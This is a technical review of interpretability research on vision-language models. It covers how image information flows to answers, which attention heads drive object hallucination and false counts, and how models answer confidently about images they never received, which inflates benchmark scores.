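The text-only loss is the explanation with the most direct support from training, because changing the objective changed attention. This doesn't show that hallucination requires a text-only loss, since Chameleon, which was also trained to generate images, still invents objects.

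The loss is also the same for every head, so it can explain differences between heads only in combination with how they attend at the start of training. A head that already attends to the image can improve the answer by attending more precisely. A head that starts with almost no image attention receives only a weak gradient to increase it, because of the softmax effect described in the previous section. The loss would then preserve or widen differences that already existed in Vicuna's queries and keys.

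### Measuring the gap in each head

The formula above gives the gap between average text and image scores for one query. Computing this gap for each of LLaVA's 1,024 heads over a few hundred captions could help separate these causes. Recomputing it without rotary encoding would show how much of the gap is due to distance, and leaving out sinks would show how much comes from a few unusual tokens. Researchers could then use the contrastive scores to check whether hallucination heads have a larger gap than harmless text-favouring heads in the same layers.

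Repeating the measurement on LLaVA after connector alignment would test the role of text training. The query and key matrices are still unchanged from Vicuna at that stage, so if the gap is already present, it must come from those matrices and the connector's vectors. A gap that appears only during visual instruction tuning would suggest that the training objective or the data causes it.

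## How image information reaches the answer through text tokens

LLaVA's hallucination heads attend mostly to text tokens, but on the text-mediated pathway that attention can still carry information about the image. If the text tokens of the request already contain information about a dog from the image tokens, the word "dog" in the answer will depend on the photograph even if the token that predicts it pays almost no attention to the image.

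### Cutting the answer off from the image

Kaduri and colleagues gave the first demonstration, working mainly with InternVL2-76B, a model about ten times the size of LLaVA-1.5-7B. When the model described 80 COCO photographs, the request tokens made up less than 5 percent of the sequence but received more than 60 percent of the attention. An attention sink among those tokens could produce the same figure, so they used attention knockout to find out what the request tokens contribute.

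To score a description, they had another language model list its objects and compare them with the objects in the model's original description:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, the original description of one photograph mentioned a pigeon, a bagel and a plastic spoon, and the description under knockout mentioned only the pigeon. This gives a precision of 1, a recall of 1/3 and an F1 of 0.5. The matching is imperfect, so even a knockout that hardly affected the model scored about 0.8, which is the practical ceiling.

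When Kaduri and colleagues stopped the generated words from attending to the image tokens in every layer, F1 was about 0.4, half of that ceiling. The model still named the main objects and described the setting, but it left out some details, such as a marine's smartphone, and got others wrong, describing his white cap as black.

When they instead stopped the request tokens from attending to the image but let the generated words attend to it, F1 fell to zero. They conclude that the request tokens are essential as a summary of the image. But in this condition the model only repeated an apology for being unable to describe images. Request tokens that never attended to the image may resemble those of a request sent without one, which the model may have learned to decline. The experiment clearly shows that text tokens can carry enough image information for a rough description, but it is weaker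 evidence that the information has to pass through them.

The tokens of the request to describe the image seem to hold the gist of the scene, but not a list of what is in it. Kaduri and colleagues kept only these tokens, discarded the image tokens and asked yes-or-no questions, for which guessing gives about 50 percent accuracy. On questions about the type of scene, accuracy was 73.5 percent, compared with 83.5 percent for the full model. On questions about whether an object was present, it was 56.7 percent, compared with 98.3 percent. Adding back the 5 percent of image tokens that received the most attention raised accuracy on the object questions to 91.7 percent.

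### Evidence for both pathways

Two other studies from late 2024 used similar methods and came to different conclusions. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) applied knockout at different depths in four LLaVA models as they answered short questions. It describes the text-mediated pathway in three stages. In the lower layers, the question tokens collect general information from the whole image. In the middle layers, they collect more specific information from the objects the question is about. In the higher layers, the last prompt token, from which the model predicts the first word of its answer, collects the result from the question tokens.

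*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) gives evidence for the direct pathway when LLaVA-1.5-7B identifies objects. The researchers replaced the image tokens of one small object, and the tokens right next to them, with an average image token. This changed only about 33 of the 576 image tokens, but it removed the object from 72 percent of the descriptions that had mentioned it. Replacing the few image tokens that have unusually large vectors, which might have summarized the whole picture, removed it from only 5 percent. So the information starts out in the object's own patches, but it could still pass from there to the request before reaching the last token. Their evidence for the direct route comes from knockout, which suggested that the last token takes object information from the image tokens in the middle to late layers.

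### Swapping states instead of blocking them

Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) explain much of this disagreement in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*. They point out that knocking out a connection tests whether the model can work without it, while causal patching tests whether the model normally uses the information at a given place. Their main experiments use Qwen3-VL-4B.

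Suppose a model is asked "What is the person holding?" about two photographs, one of a person holding a kite and the other of a person holding a banana. Salazar and colleagues run the model on the kite photograph but replace the states of all question tokens, in every layer, with those from the banana photograph. The image tokens still carry "kite", while the question tokens carry whatever they collected from the banana photograph. The model relied on the image tokens if it answers "kite", and on the question tokens if it answers "banana".

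They tested three tasks: recognition (what an object is), spatial relations (where one object is relative to another) and localization (where an object is in the picture). For the last two, they made the second photograph by mirroring the first, which swaps left and right. They also used simple drawings of coloured shapes. The table shows how often the answer followed the text tokens.

| Task | Drawings, 4B model | Photographs, 4B model | Photographs, 32B model |
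|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 0.0% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Spatial relations | 98.0% | 91.4% | 99.1% |
| Localization | 0.0% | 89.9% | 94.1% |

Recognition relies on the direct pathway, while judging spatial relations relies on the text-mediated one. Localization uses the direct pathway for a single shape on a white background but the text-mediated one for photographs, perhaps because the model first has to find the right object among others. The 4B model's recognition figure for photographs, 3.3 percent, represents only two of 61 pairs, but the larger models show the same pattern.

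Salazar and colleagues also patched one layer at a time and measured how far the answer moved:

restoration score = (P patched − P original) / (P other − P original)

Each P is the probability the model gives to the answer that is correct for the other photograph. The three values come from the patched run, the unmodified run and a run on the other photograph. If patching raises the probability of "right" from 0.02 to 0.50, and a run on the mirrored photograph gives 0.98, the score is 0.5.

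For spatial relations, patching the image tokens changes the answer only until around the middle of the model, where patching the question tokens starts to change it. By then, the model could still answer correctly even if the last token gave the image no attention. For recognition, patching the image tokens still changes the answer in the late layers, and patching the question tokens has no effect in any layer.

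When Salazar and colleagues listed the possible answers in the request ("Answer only with circle, square, star, triangle"), recognition shifted towards the text-mediated pathway, whereas merely rephrasing the question made no difference. This may be because image information can collect at the listed word it matches. Three of the six question types in Zhang and colleagues' study also name the options, as in "Which piece of furniture is striated, bed or door?", which may be partly why they found text mediation throughout.

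### When one pathway is blocked, the other takes over

Cutting the last token off from the image does not ruin recognition, which suggests that recognition does not depend on the direct pathway. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when Salazar and colleagues blocked one connection in all layers.

| Model and task | Accuracy before | Last token cut off from image | Question cut off from image | Last token cut off from question |
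|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, recognition in photographs | 97.9% | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, relations in photographs | 85.1% | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, localization in photographs | 55.7% | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, recognition of drawn shapes | 100.0% | −0.5 | −75.5 | −16.5 |

In Qwen3-VL-4B, blocking any single path does little harm to recognition. The question tokens also hold the object's identity, and the model uses that copy when it loses access to the original in the image tokens. Salazar and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the photograph with random noise while giving the question tokens the states they had with the real photograph. The model then named the object correctly in 82 percent of cases, compared with 10 percent when it had no image information. In the kite example, the same kind of copy had almost no influence because the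 image tokens were present and competed with it.

An ablation can therefore show what a model could do without a component rather than how the model normally uses it. The patching results show that the direct pathway normally determines the answer during recognition, although the first row of the table, read alone, might suggest that the pathway is unused. The same caution applies to Yang and colleagues' ablations of single heads.

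LLaVA-1.5-7B is harder to explain. When the question tokens can't attend to the image, its accuracy on shape recognition falls to 24.5 percent, the same as without an image, even though the last token can still attend to all the image tokens. Yet Salazar and colleagues report that patching gives broadly similar results for LLaVA and Qwen, with recognition using the direct pathway. Perhaps LLaVA can use the direct pathway only if the question tokens first encode that an image is present, as InternVL2's apologies would suggest. Or LLaVA may depend more on the text-mediated pathway than the patching results imply.

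### Which heads and tokens carry the information

In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) looked for the heads that move image information into text tokens, including the last token of the prompt. They asked ten models to name the main object in a photograph. When they cut single heads off from the image in LLaVA-1.5-7B, in 80 percent of cases no head accounted for more than 5 percent of the effect on the answer's logit, probably because other heads made up for the loss.

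They therefore cut off many heads at once, in different combinations, and fitted a linear model to the results:

predicted logit = b + θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is 1 if head i can still use the image and 0 if it can't, and θᵢ is the head's estimated contribution. In every model, the formula accounted on average for at least 77 percent of the variation in the logit, so the heads' contributions roughly add up. The formula also reproduced the model's answer with fewer heads than a ranking by single ablations or by image attention did.

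The heads with large contributions were mostly in the middle and later layers, and a head's contribution did not correlate significantly with its image attention. In the LLaVA models, many heads in the early layers attended strongly to the image but contributed almost nothing. This seems to contradict Bi and colleagues, who found that removing such early heads did the most damage. But they removed the heads completely, while Kim and colleagues only blocked the heads' access to the image. The damage Bi and colleagues saw may have come from losing what those heads do with text.

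Attention was a somewhat better guide to which individual image tokens mattered. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the correlation between a token's attention and its contribution to the answer was 0.70, but many highly attended tokens were unimportant. Some were probably attention sinks, and others may have held information that doesn't help to name the object. Only a few of the tokens on the object mattered, along with some in the background.

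Kim and colleagues also found that the image information went mainly to the last token, a colon, and to pieces of the word "ASSISTANT" before it, which marks the start of the model's turn. Hardly any went to the words of the question. When only the colon and the pieces of "ASSISTANT" could receive image information, the logit kept 98 percent of its value.

This complicates the division into two pathways. Salazar and colleagues count only the words of the question as text and never patch or block markers such as "ASSISTANT". If information passes from the image through a marker to the last token, they count it as direct, even though the last token need not attend to the image. Since image tokens still affect recognition in late layers, this indirect route would have to operate late too. But it may explain why cutting the last token off from the image has so little effect.

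### Longer answers

Most of these experiments use one-word answers. A model writing a caption or a chain of reasoning has many more chances to attend to the image again. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) blocked Qwen2.5-VL-32B's access to the image at different points during its answer. They kept everything the model had already computed, including the image information stored in the question tokens.

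The main tasks were counting coloured shapes in drawings and counting objects in photographs. When the model gave only the number, blocking its access to the image throughout the answer did not reduce accuracy. Blocking access while the model processed the question did reduce it, so the question tokens must have collected the information needed for the count. When the model reasoned step by step, blocking the image from the start of the answer lowered accuracy by 24 to 28 points on one set of drawings. The loss was about a third smaller if the block began after 32 tokens, and it nearly disappeared if the block began after 64. Accuracy did not fall when the model was told to reason but had to answer at once, so the instruction itself did not cause the loss.

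Step-by-step answers seem to need the image only when the text lacks the necessary facts. When Osaka and colleagues supplied a list of every shape with its colour and position, the answers no longer needed the image. They still needed it when the list left out the colours.

The model's own words can also carry image information to the answer. In another task, the model first wrote which quarter of a drawing contained, for example, the only red triangle, and then had to count the blue objects in that quarter. Accuracy fell by 16.7 points when Osaka and colleagues blocked the image just before the model wrote the first colour it needed, but did not fall when they waited until the text contained enough colours to determine the answer.

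They also replaced the keys and values of the image tokens with those from a drawing with a different count. This shifted the model's answers towards the other drawing's count only when they did it before the model had written the colours. The model may have settled on a number by the time it had written them, so the experiment can't separate the effect of writing the colours down from the effect of having nearly finished. It does show that the same model can depend heavily on the image at one word and hardly at all a few dozen words later.

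Text tokens carry image information beyond their visible words. Osaka and colleagues had the model continue an answer from the same 64 tokens each time. Blocking access to the image from that point on lowered the score by 6 points when the question tokens had been able to attend to the image, and by 14 points when they had not.

Text tokens don't store everything about an image, however. In *Seen, Said, or Forgotten?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which a model had mentioned one fact about an image but not another. After they removed access to the image, the model could still use the fact it had mentioned but had no reliable trace of the other, even though the image had been available while it wrote. The causal mask may explain this. Tokens written before a question can't attend to it, so they can't use it to select information from the image, as the question's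 own tokens can.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether attention during the first question predicts which parts of an image later answers will depend on. In 200 conversations with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.10), and keeping the most attended regions worked worse than keeping random ones. For example, if the first question is about the objects on a table, the model may attend little to a clock on the wall, even though a later question is about the clock.

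### What low image attention is worth as evidence

A model that neglects the image will usually show low image attention, but so will a model that collected the relevant information earlier. Low attention is therefore weak evidence of neglect. As an invented example, suppose that a model neglects the image for 20 percent of the words in its captions, and that image attention is low for 90 percent of those words and for 80 percent of the others. Seeing low attention at a word then raises the probability of neglect only from 20 to 22 percent.

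Low attention to the image is limited evidence that a word is ungrounded, because grounded words can have low attention too. Words for spatial relations often do, since the model usually answers from image information already in the text tokens. So do words that repeat facts the model has already written down.

### Does naming an object require the direct pathway?

Defenders of attention as a measure can reasonably reply that hallucination heads are defined by their effect on object words, and that recognition is the task that uses the direct pathway. If the model has to get "dog" or "bench" straight from the image tokens, low image attention at that word would be a bad sign.

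With photographs, the recognition answers of Qwen3-VL-8B and 32B followed the image tokens in every pair. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* confirms in three models Neo and colleagues' finding that classifying an object depends on the object's own image tokens. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026), a study of conflicts between images and linguistic expectations, reports that patching text tokens changed at most 2 percent of answers in nine models. Patching only the image tokens had nearly the full effect in the LLaVA models but only 70 percent of it in Qwen2-VL, so some of Qwen2-VL's image information appears to be in text positions.

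Osaka and colleagues' results also support the reply, at least indirectly. A long caption resembles step-by-step reasoning more than it resembles a one-word answer, and an object the caption has not yet mentioned is a fact not yet in the text. InternVL2's low accuracy on object questions when it had only its request tokens supports the same conclusion. A model probably needs the image tokens to mention a small background object for the first time.

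But the reply doesn't justify inferring that a model neglects the image from its low attention to it. Salazar and colleagues did not test captions, and listing a few options was enough to shift recognition towards the text. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model in which Yang and colleagues mapped the hallucination heads, cutting the last token off from the image lowered shape recognition by half a point, while cutting the question off from the image lowered it by 75.5 points. Whatever its explanation, this result doesn't support treating the last token's attention to the image as a measure of what LLaVA uses.

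The pathways also describe connections between tokens, not the work of individual heads. Some of the 1,024 heads must take information from the image for the direct pathway to operate, but the 20 hallucination heads can attend almost entirely to text while other heads in the same layers take in that information. The low image attention of those 20 heads shows only where they get their own input. The direct pathway also doesn't need much image attention, since Kim and colleagues found no link between a head's image attention and its contribution in this kind of task.

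Zohrabi and colleagues compared average image attention at the same position in a caption and found that invented objects did not stand out from real ones. This suggests that low attention does not reveal neglect of the image, because if it did, invented objects should have had noticeably lower image attention.

Patching could show where a particular word comes from. One would run the model on the dog photograph and on a version with a real bench in the field, using the same caption up to "In the background, there is a", then separately swap the states of the image tokens, the request and the earlier caption words between the two runs. If "bench" becomes much more likely only when the image tokens come from the version with the bench, the model is using the direct pathway for that word. If "bench" is about equally likely whichever photograph the states come from, the model is writing it from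 the language prior, however much attention the image receives.

A simpler measurement, of how much each word in a caption depends on the image, suggests that many errors come from the language prior. *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* (2026) classifies caption words this way. Invented objects were more frequent in and around words that hardly depended on the image, and they were often objects that commonly appear with something the caption had already mentioned. Some of this may be due to position in the caption, but it is evidence about what the model used, which attention weights alone do not provide.

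## When text decides the answer: conflicting prompts and missing images

A head can give most of its attention to the image and still push the answer towards what the text suggests. Attention weights alone cannot reveal this, because they leave out the value vectors. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits each head's output by source and measures how each part affects the answer.

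### Splitting a head's output

A head's output is a sum with one term for each token it attends to, so it divides exactly into two parts:

head output = Σ (weight × value) over image tokens + Σ (weight × value) over text tokens

Cheng and colleagues switch off one part of one head at a time and record how a score s for the answer changes. For a yes-or-no question, s is log P(Yes) − log P(No), which is positive when the model favours "Yes". For a caption, s is the log probability of the word the model has chosen. The two effects are:

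image effect = s(both parts) − s(text part only)

text effect = s(both parts) − s(image part only)

The split comes after softmax, so removing one part leaves the weights in the other part unchanged, unlike in attention knockout.

The visual reliance index (VRI) is the image part's share of the two effects, ignoring their signs:

VRI = |image effect| / (|image effect| + |text effect|)

A head with an index near 1 influences the answer mainly through its image part, and a head with an index near 0 mainly through its text part. The index does not measure how much influence the head has. A head with image and text effects of 0.001 and 0.009 has the same index, 0.1, as a head with effects of 0.1 and 0.9.

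Measuring both effects directly for all heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B would take 2,048 extra runs for every word. Cheng and colleagues instead estimate them from a single run, by calculating how sensitive the score is to small changes in each head's output. They checked the estimates against actual removals on 50 questions, with 32 heads per question. The estimates had the right sign for both effects in 86.7 percent of cases, and were more accurate for heads with a low index than for randomly chosen heads.

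The split classifies information by the token a head reads it from, not by its original source. Image information that arrives by the text-mediated pathway counts towards the text part, so a head with a low index may still use information from the image.

### A head that attends to the image but favours the text

Suppose someone asks LLaVA "Is there a bench in the image?" about the photograph of the dog. The table gives invented numbers for one head. The third column shows how much the head would change the score if it gave all its attention to that token.

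| Token | Attention | Effect at full attention | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of grass | 0.50 | −0.4 | −0.20 |
| Patch of the dog | 0.30 | +0.2 | +0.06 |
| "bench" | 0.15 | +4.0 | +0.60 |
| "there" | 0.05 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

The head gives 80 percent of its attention to the image, but its image part lowers the score by only 0.14, while its text part raises it by 0.60. Its visual reliance index is therefore 0.19. If the rest of the model contributes −0.30 and the contributions add up, the total is +0.16 and the model answers "Yes". Removing the head's text part would lower the total to −0.44 and change the answer to "No", while removing its image part would raise the total to +0.30 and leave the answer as "Yes".

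In real heads, image attention moderately predicts how much the image part matters. On questions from POPE, a yes-or-no test about objects, Cheng and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.58 between a head's image attention and the size of the image part's effect. But attention did not predict the direction of the effect. The image part lowered the score in 50.3 percent of all cases, and in 51.5 percent of cases among the tenth of heads with the most image attention.

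The second figure does not establish Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that image content often works against the model's decision. The score measures a preference for "Yes", and half of POPE's questions are about absent objects, so a helpful image part should lower the score on those questions. An even split could come from heads that always help or from heads that move the score at random, and only a comparison with the correct answers would distinguish the two. A head also needed just 14 percent image attention to be in the top tenth, so the group may include many heads that attend mainly to text.

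In Cheng and colleagues' view, the hallmark of hallucination is a head whose text part promotes a word while its image part opposes it. Their remedy, which the next section covers, weakens the text part of such heads. They acknowledge that some errors involve no such conflict. If the model has already represented a pink banana as an ordinary yellow one, both parts of a head will support "yellow", and attending more to the image will not help.

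### Requests that contain a false count

Researchers can create a conflict by putting a false statement in the prompt. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* tested three 7B models this way, using for each model only photographs whose objects it had already counted correctly. The prompts asked the model to describe one to five more objects than the photograph showed, for example "the four waterlilies" in a photograph of three.

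When a photograph showed two to four objects, the models usually gave the true number and accepted the false number in the prompt in about 20 to 40 percent of cases. When it showed more than four, they accepted the false number in up to 80 or 90 percent of cases. In one extreme test, a model described fifty-nine cats in a photograph of nine. The models had counted the objects in these photographs correctly, so inability to count does not explain the errors. But they had been less confident in their counts above four, which may have made them easier to mislead.

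The researchers then replaced each head's output with its average and ranked the heads by how often this changed the answer from the false count to the true one. The table shows the effect of removing the top three heads together in Qwen2-VL and the top ten in the other two models.

| Model | False count, before | False count, after | True count, before | True count, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
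| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 42.6% | 1.4% | 45.7% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 56.5% | 3.2% | 37.7% | 70.7% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 64.1% | 10.2% | 30.5% | 70.9% |

Removing the same number of random heads from the same layers lowered the rate of false counts by less than 6 points. Removing the selected heads also made the models much less likely to repeat a false colour from the request, so these heads are not specific to numbers.

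The most influential head in all three models is in layer 0, the first layer, so no earlier layer has mixed information from other tokens into the words. A head there can pass "four" on to "waterlilies", but it has no count from the image to compare with that number. Removing the head may therefore leave the image's influence unchanged and make the false number harder for later layers to read. After the removal, the models could still repeat a sentence from the request at least 96 percent of the time, so they had not lost the ability to copy in general, although that sentence contained no number.

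The study also provides some of the best evidence that heads inherit their roles from the base language model. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL both started from Qwen2 but use different image encoders and connectors. They share five of their ten most influential heads, including the top two, heads 3 and 6 of layer 0. Two random lists of ten from several hundred heads would share fewer than one on average. This comparison identifies heads by their effect on the answer, while the one between LLaVA and Vicuna relied on similar attention maps.

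### Heads that drive the error and heads that resist it

*Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* deals with questions that presuppose something false, such as an object that is not in the picture. The researchers patched heads in five models, using runs on the same image with a misleading and a neutral question, and measured how strongly the model preferred the false answer:

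advantage = log P(false answer) − log P(true answer)

For example, if swapping in a head's output from the neutral run lowers the advantage in the misleading run from 1.2 to 0.9, the head was contributing to the error and gets a score of 0.3. If the swap raises the advantage, the head was counteracting the error and its score is negative.

In all five models, both kinds of head were mainly in the middle and deep layers. On average, the driving heads' scores added up to about 1.5 times those of the resisting heads. The resisting effect was more concentrated, with its five strongest heads accounting for 27 percent of it, compared with 14 percent for the driving effect.

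The researchers tested these roles on 500 new cases by removing groups of heads while the model wrote its answer. Removing driving heads reduced errors in every model, and removing resisting heads increased them. Removing random heads made little difference. The benefit of removing driving heads varied a lot between models. The error rate fell from 44.4 to 22.4 percent in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, but only from 28.8 to 22.5 percent in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Most errors remained in the model listed as LLaVA-7B, where the rate fell from 86.4 to 66.1 percent.

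The resisting heads suggest that some components of these models often counteract the false answer but are outweighed. But the ratio of 1.5 does not measure the relative influence of text and image, because the image is the same in both runs and the method detects only heads whose output changes with the question. A head that delivers the same image information in both runs scores zero, no matter how much it contributes to the true answer.

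### When the image wins by default

Text does not always decide the answer, and an image can override a model's stored knowledge even when the question calls for that knowledge. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) showed five models pictures of familiar objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. When asked for the colour in the picture, the models were right at least 86 percent of the time. When asked for the object's usual colour, they gave it only 18 to 56 percent of the time, compared with 92 to 96 percent when the picture showed the object in its usual colour.

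To find the heads that supply the knowledge, Lietzow and colleagues swapped head outputs between the two questions about the same picture. They did this only at the last token of the prompt, and only for pictures where the model had answered both questions correctly. Between 2.5 and 4.8 percent of heads had a marked effect, concentrated in the second half of the network.

Most of the effect came from heads that promoted the answer the question called for. Removing all of them changed 68 to 96 percent of the answers based on knowledge, but only 0.8 to 7.5 percent of those based on the picture. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that the models answer from the picture by default and rely on these heads to answer from knowledge instead.

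The contrast is probably less extreme than these figures suggest, because they come from heads chosen because they responded when the question changed. When Lietzow and colleagues selected heads by changing the picture instead, removing those heads altered between 1.8 and 40.6 percent of picture-based answers, depending on the model. So answers about the picture also depend on particular heads, at least in some models.

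The result also held, less strongly, for 17 to 33 other unusual images per model, such as a snowplough clearing sand. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) likewise reports that a small set of heads in the upper layers determines the outcome of such conflicts. Some of these heads favour the image and others favour the model's stored knowledge, and intervening on them can shift the answer either way.

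These heads can attend mostly to the image and still be necessary for an answer that contradicts it. In Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the heads identified by Lietzow and colleagues gave the image about 19 to 24 percentage points less attention when the question was about the usual colour. In PaliGemma, they gave it 50 to 90 percent of their attention whichever question the model was answering. They were necessary for the answer "red" even while attending mostly to a picture of a blue strawberry. This is probably because PaliGemma, unlike LLaVA, lets image tokens attend to the question, so the same tokens can carry different information depending on what the user asks.

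### Why the heads are in different layers

Together with the work on invented objects by Yang and colleagues, these studies place the important heads at several depths.

| What competes with the image | How the researchers found the heads | Where the heads are |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations from the caption so far | Removing each head and comparing invented with real objects | Middle and deep layers |
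| A false number in the request | Removing each head and checking the count in the answer | Layer 0, with others up to the middle |
| A false premise in the question | Exchanging head outputs between a misleading and a neutral question | Middle and deep layers |
| Knowledge stored in the model | Exchanging head outputs at the last token between two questions | Second half |

Part of the difference comes from how soon the competing information is available. A false number is a word in the request, so a head can copy it in the first layer. The usual colour of strawberries isn't in the prompt, so the model has to retrieve it over several layers before any head can bring it to the answer.

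Lietzow and colleagues changed heads only at the last token, and they warn that this may underestimate components that act earlier in the sequence. For example, a layer-0 head that passes "four" on to "waterlilies" acts on the words of the request, so an experiment confined to the last token would miss it even if the answer depended on it completely.

The counting study and the study of false premises also have no models in common, so we can't tell from their results how much of the difference between layer 0 and the middle layers is due to the method. Running both procedures on one model would answer this.

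Captions with invented objects differ from all these conflicts because the request does not mention the objects. LLaVA's request did not mention a bench in the field, so a head that copies claims from the request had nothing to copy. The counting study offers some evidence that the two kinds of error depend on different heads. Removing the heads that copied false counts changed accuracy on POPE by at most one point, although POPE's yes-or-no questions are only a rough substitute for captions.

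The heads that cause errors after a false premise are more likely to overlap with the hallucination heads, since both groups lie in the middle and deep layers. But this is weak evidence, because heads that help to name real objects lie in those layers too. A better test would be to check whether the same individual heads appear in both groups in the same version of LLaVA.

### Questions about images that are not there

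A more extreme case is a question about an image that the model never received. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, call an answer a "mirage" if it describes such an image without any sign of doubt. Their test, Phantom-0, has 200 questions, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", in 20 categories. They sent each question without an image or further instructions.

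The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, they confidently described visual details in more than 60 percent of cases. With added instructions like those developers often use in benchmark tests, most models did so 90 to 100 percent of the time. Some runs had reasoning switched off or set low, which may have raised the rates.

Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any images. "Normal" was among the most frequent answers, but diagnoses of disease together outnumbered it and included heart attacks and melanoma. If an upload fails unnoticed, a user could receive such a diagnosis with no sign that the model had no image.

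OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports a similar test on CharXiv, a benchmark about scientific charts. With all the images removed, OpenAI's earlier model o3 still gave confident answers about them 86.7 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for GPT-5. The contrast with Phantom-0 may come from the questions or the settings, since OpenAI tested GPT-5 with reasoning switched on.

The drop from o3 to GPT-5 shows that the behaviour can change a lot from one model to the next. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 came out after GPT-5 and still described missing images in the test by Asadi and colleagues, so the drop was not part of a general decline. All these models date from 2025, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

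When the image is missing, the sequence contains no image tokens, so the preference of some heads for text over image tokens cannot explain why the model describes an image. The model writes the description from the question and the language prior, and does not report that the image is absent. Attention heads help produce this text, as they do any text, but outside researchers have not examined the heads of these closed models. Asadi and colleagues say they did not identify the internal mechanism.

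### The same answer with and without the image

A model that invents a missing image might also ignore an image that is present. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. They asked each question with and without its image. They labelled the answer with the image "mirage-like" if the two answers agreed and used similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the model said it could not answer without the image.

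They also rephrased every question four times and looked for pairs of versions with different labels, so that each pair had the same image and nearly the same question. They then tested whether a simple linear classifier could distinguish the two kinds of answer using the model's internal states while the image was present. Using attention outputs, the classifier was right 64 to 81 percent of the time, depending on the benchmark, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

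These results show that the model's internal states differ between the two kinds of answer, but the labels are only a rough proxy for neglect of the image. A model that answers that a banana is yellow both with and without a photograph may have used the photograph in the first case and guessed in the second. The classifier could also be responding to wording that makes a model more likely to report that an image is missing. A classifier based on the words of the response did worse, which makes a purely verbal explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

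Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers directly from patterns in the text. In the other, it forms an internal representation of an image that does not exist and answers as if it had seen it. They base this distinction on differences between benchmarks and leave causal tests to future work. Patching could test it, for example by replacing the supposed image representation and checking whether the answer changes with it.

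### Judging grounding by benchmark scores

If a model can answer questions about images without seeing them, its score on those questions does not measure how well it uses images. Asadi and colleagues quantify the problem with a ratio:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

The average mirage score across four leading models and six benchmarks was 70 to 80 percent. The paper also reports that, for every combination of model and benchmark, accuracy without images was higher than the further gain from adding them, which would put every mirage score above 50 percent.

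The counts they give for three of the benchmarks vary more. The table shows accuracy without and with images, and the mirage score calculated from the two.

| Model | MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | MicroVQA (microscopy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 47.9 / 76.0 = 63% | 43.9 / 65.5 = 67% | 43.8 / 61.5 = 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 / 68.0 = 73% | 49.2 / 65.9 = 75% | 44.9 / 63.5 = 71% |
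| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6 / 81.0 = 55% | 37.9 / 77.8 = 49% | 32.1 / 68.8 = 47% |

Two of Gemini 3 Pro's scores are below 50 percent, perhaps because these counts come from different runs. The model is less accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro without images but more accurate with them, so adding images improves its accuracy much more.

The ratio also includes lucky guesses. The questions in MMMU-Pro have four options, so random guessing would get 25 percent right. Subtracting those 25 points from both of GPT-5.1's accuracies lowers its mirage score from 63 to 45 percent. Guessing raises the score more on VQA-RAD, a set of yes-or-no questions about medical scans. A model with 80 percent accuracy that tossed a coin whenever the image was missing would still have a mirage score of 63 percent.

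But luck cannot explain everything. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on questions about chest X-rays, without the images. On unseen test questions, it beat the leading vision-language models and scored more than 10 percent higher than radiologists. The model could not process images, so its success must come from patterns in the questions and answer options.

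Developers sometimes look for questions that a model can answer from the text alone by telling it that the image is missing and asking it to guess. This finds too few of them, so a benchmark can pass the test and still contain many. GPT-5.1 was less accurate on three benchmarks with this instruction than with the question alone. On MMMU-Pro, the instruction lowered accuracy in 23 subjects and raised it in five. Asadi and colleagues infer that the model answers in a different mode when it behaves as though an image were present. Alternatively, the instruction might just make the model more cautious.

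The B-Clean filter removes every question that at least one of the compared models answered correctly without the image. It left only 23 to 26 percent of the questions in three benchmarks and changed the ranking of the models on two. On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5 to 15.4 percent.

Some of this loss comes from the filter itself. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49 percent of the questions, and the filter would remove those questions. The filter also tends to keep questions whose official answer is wrong, because models rarely give that answer. The scores on the remaining questions therefore do not measure vision alone, and Asadi and colleagues recommend using them only to compare the models used in the filtering.

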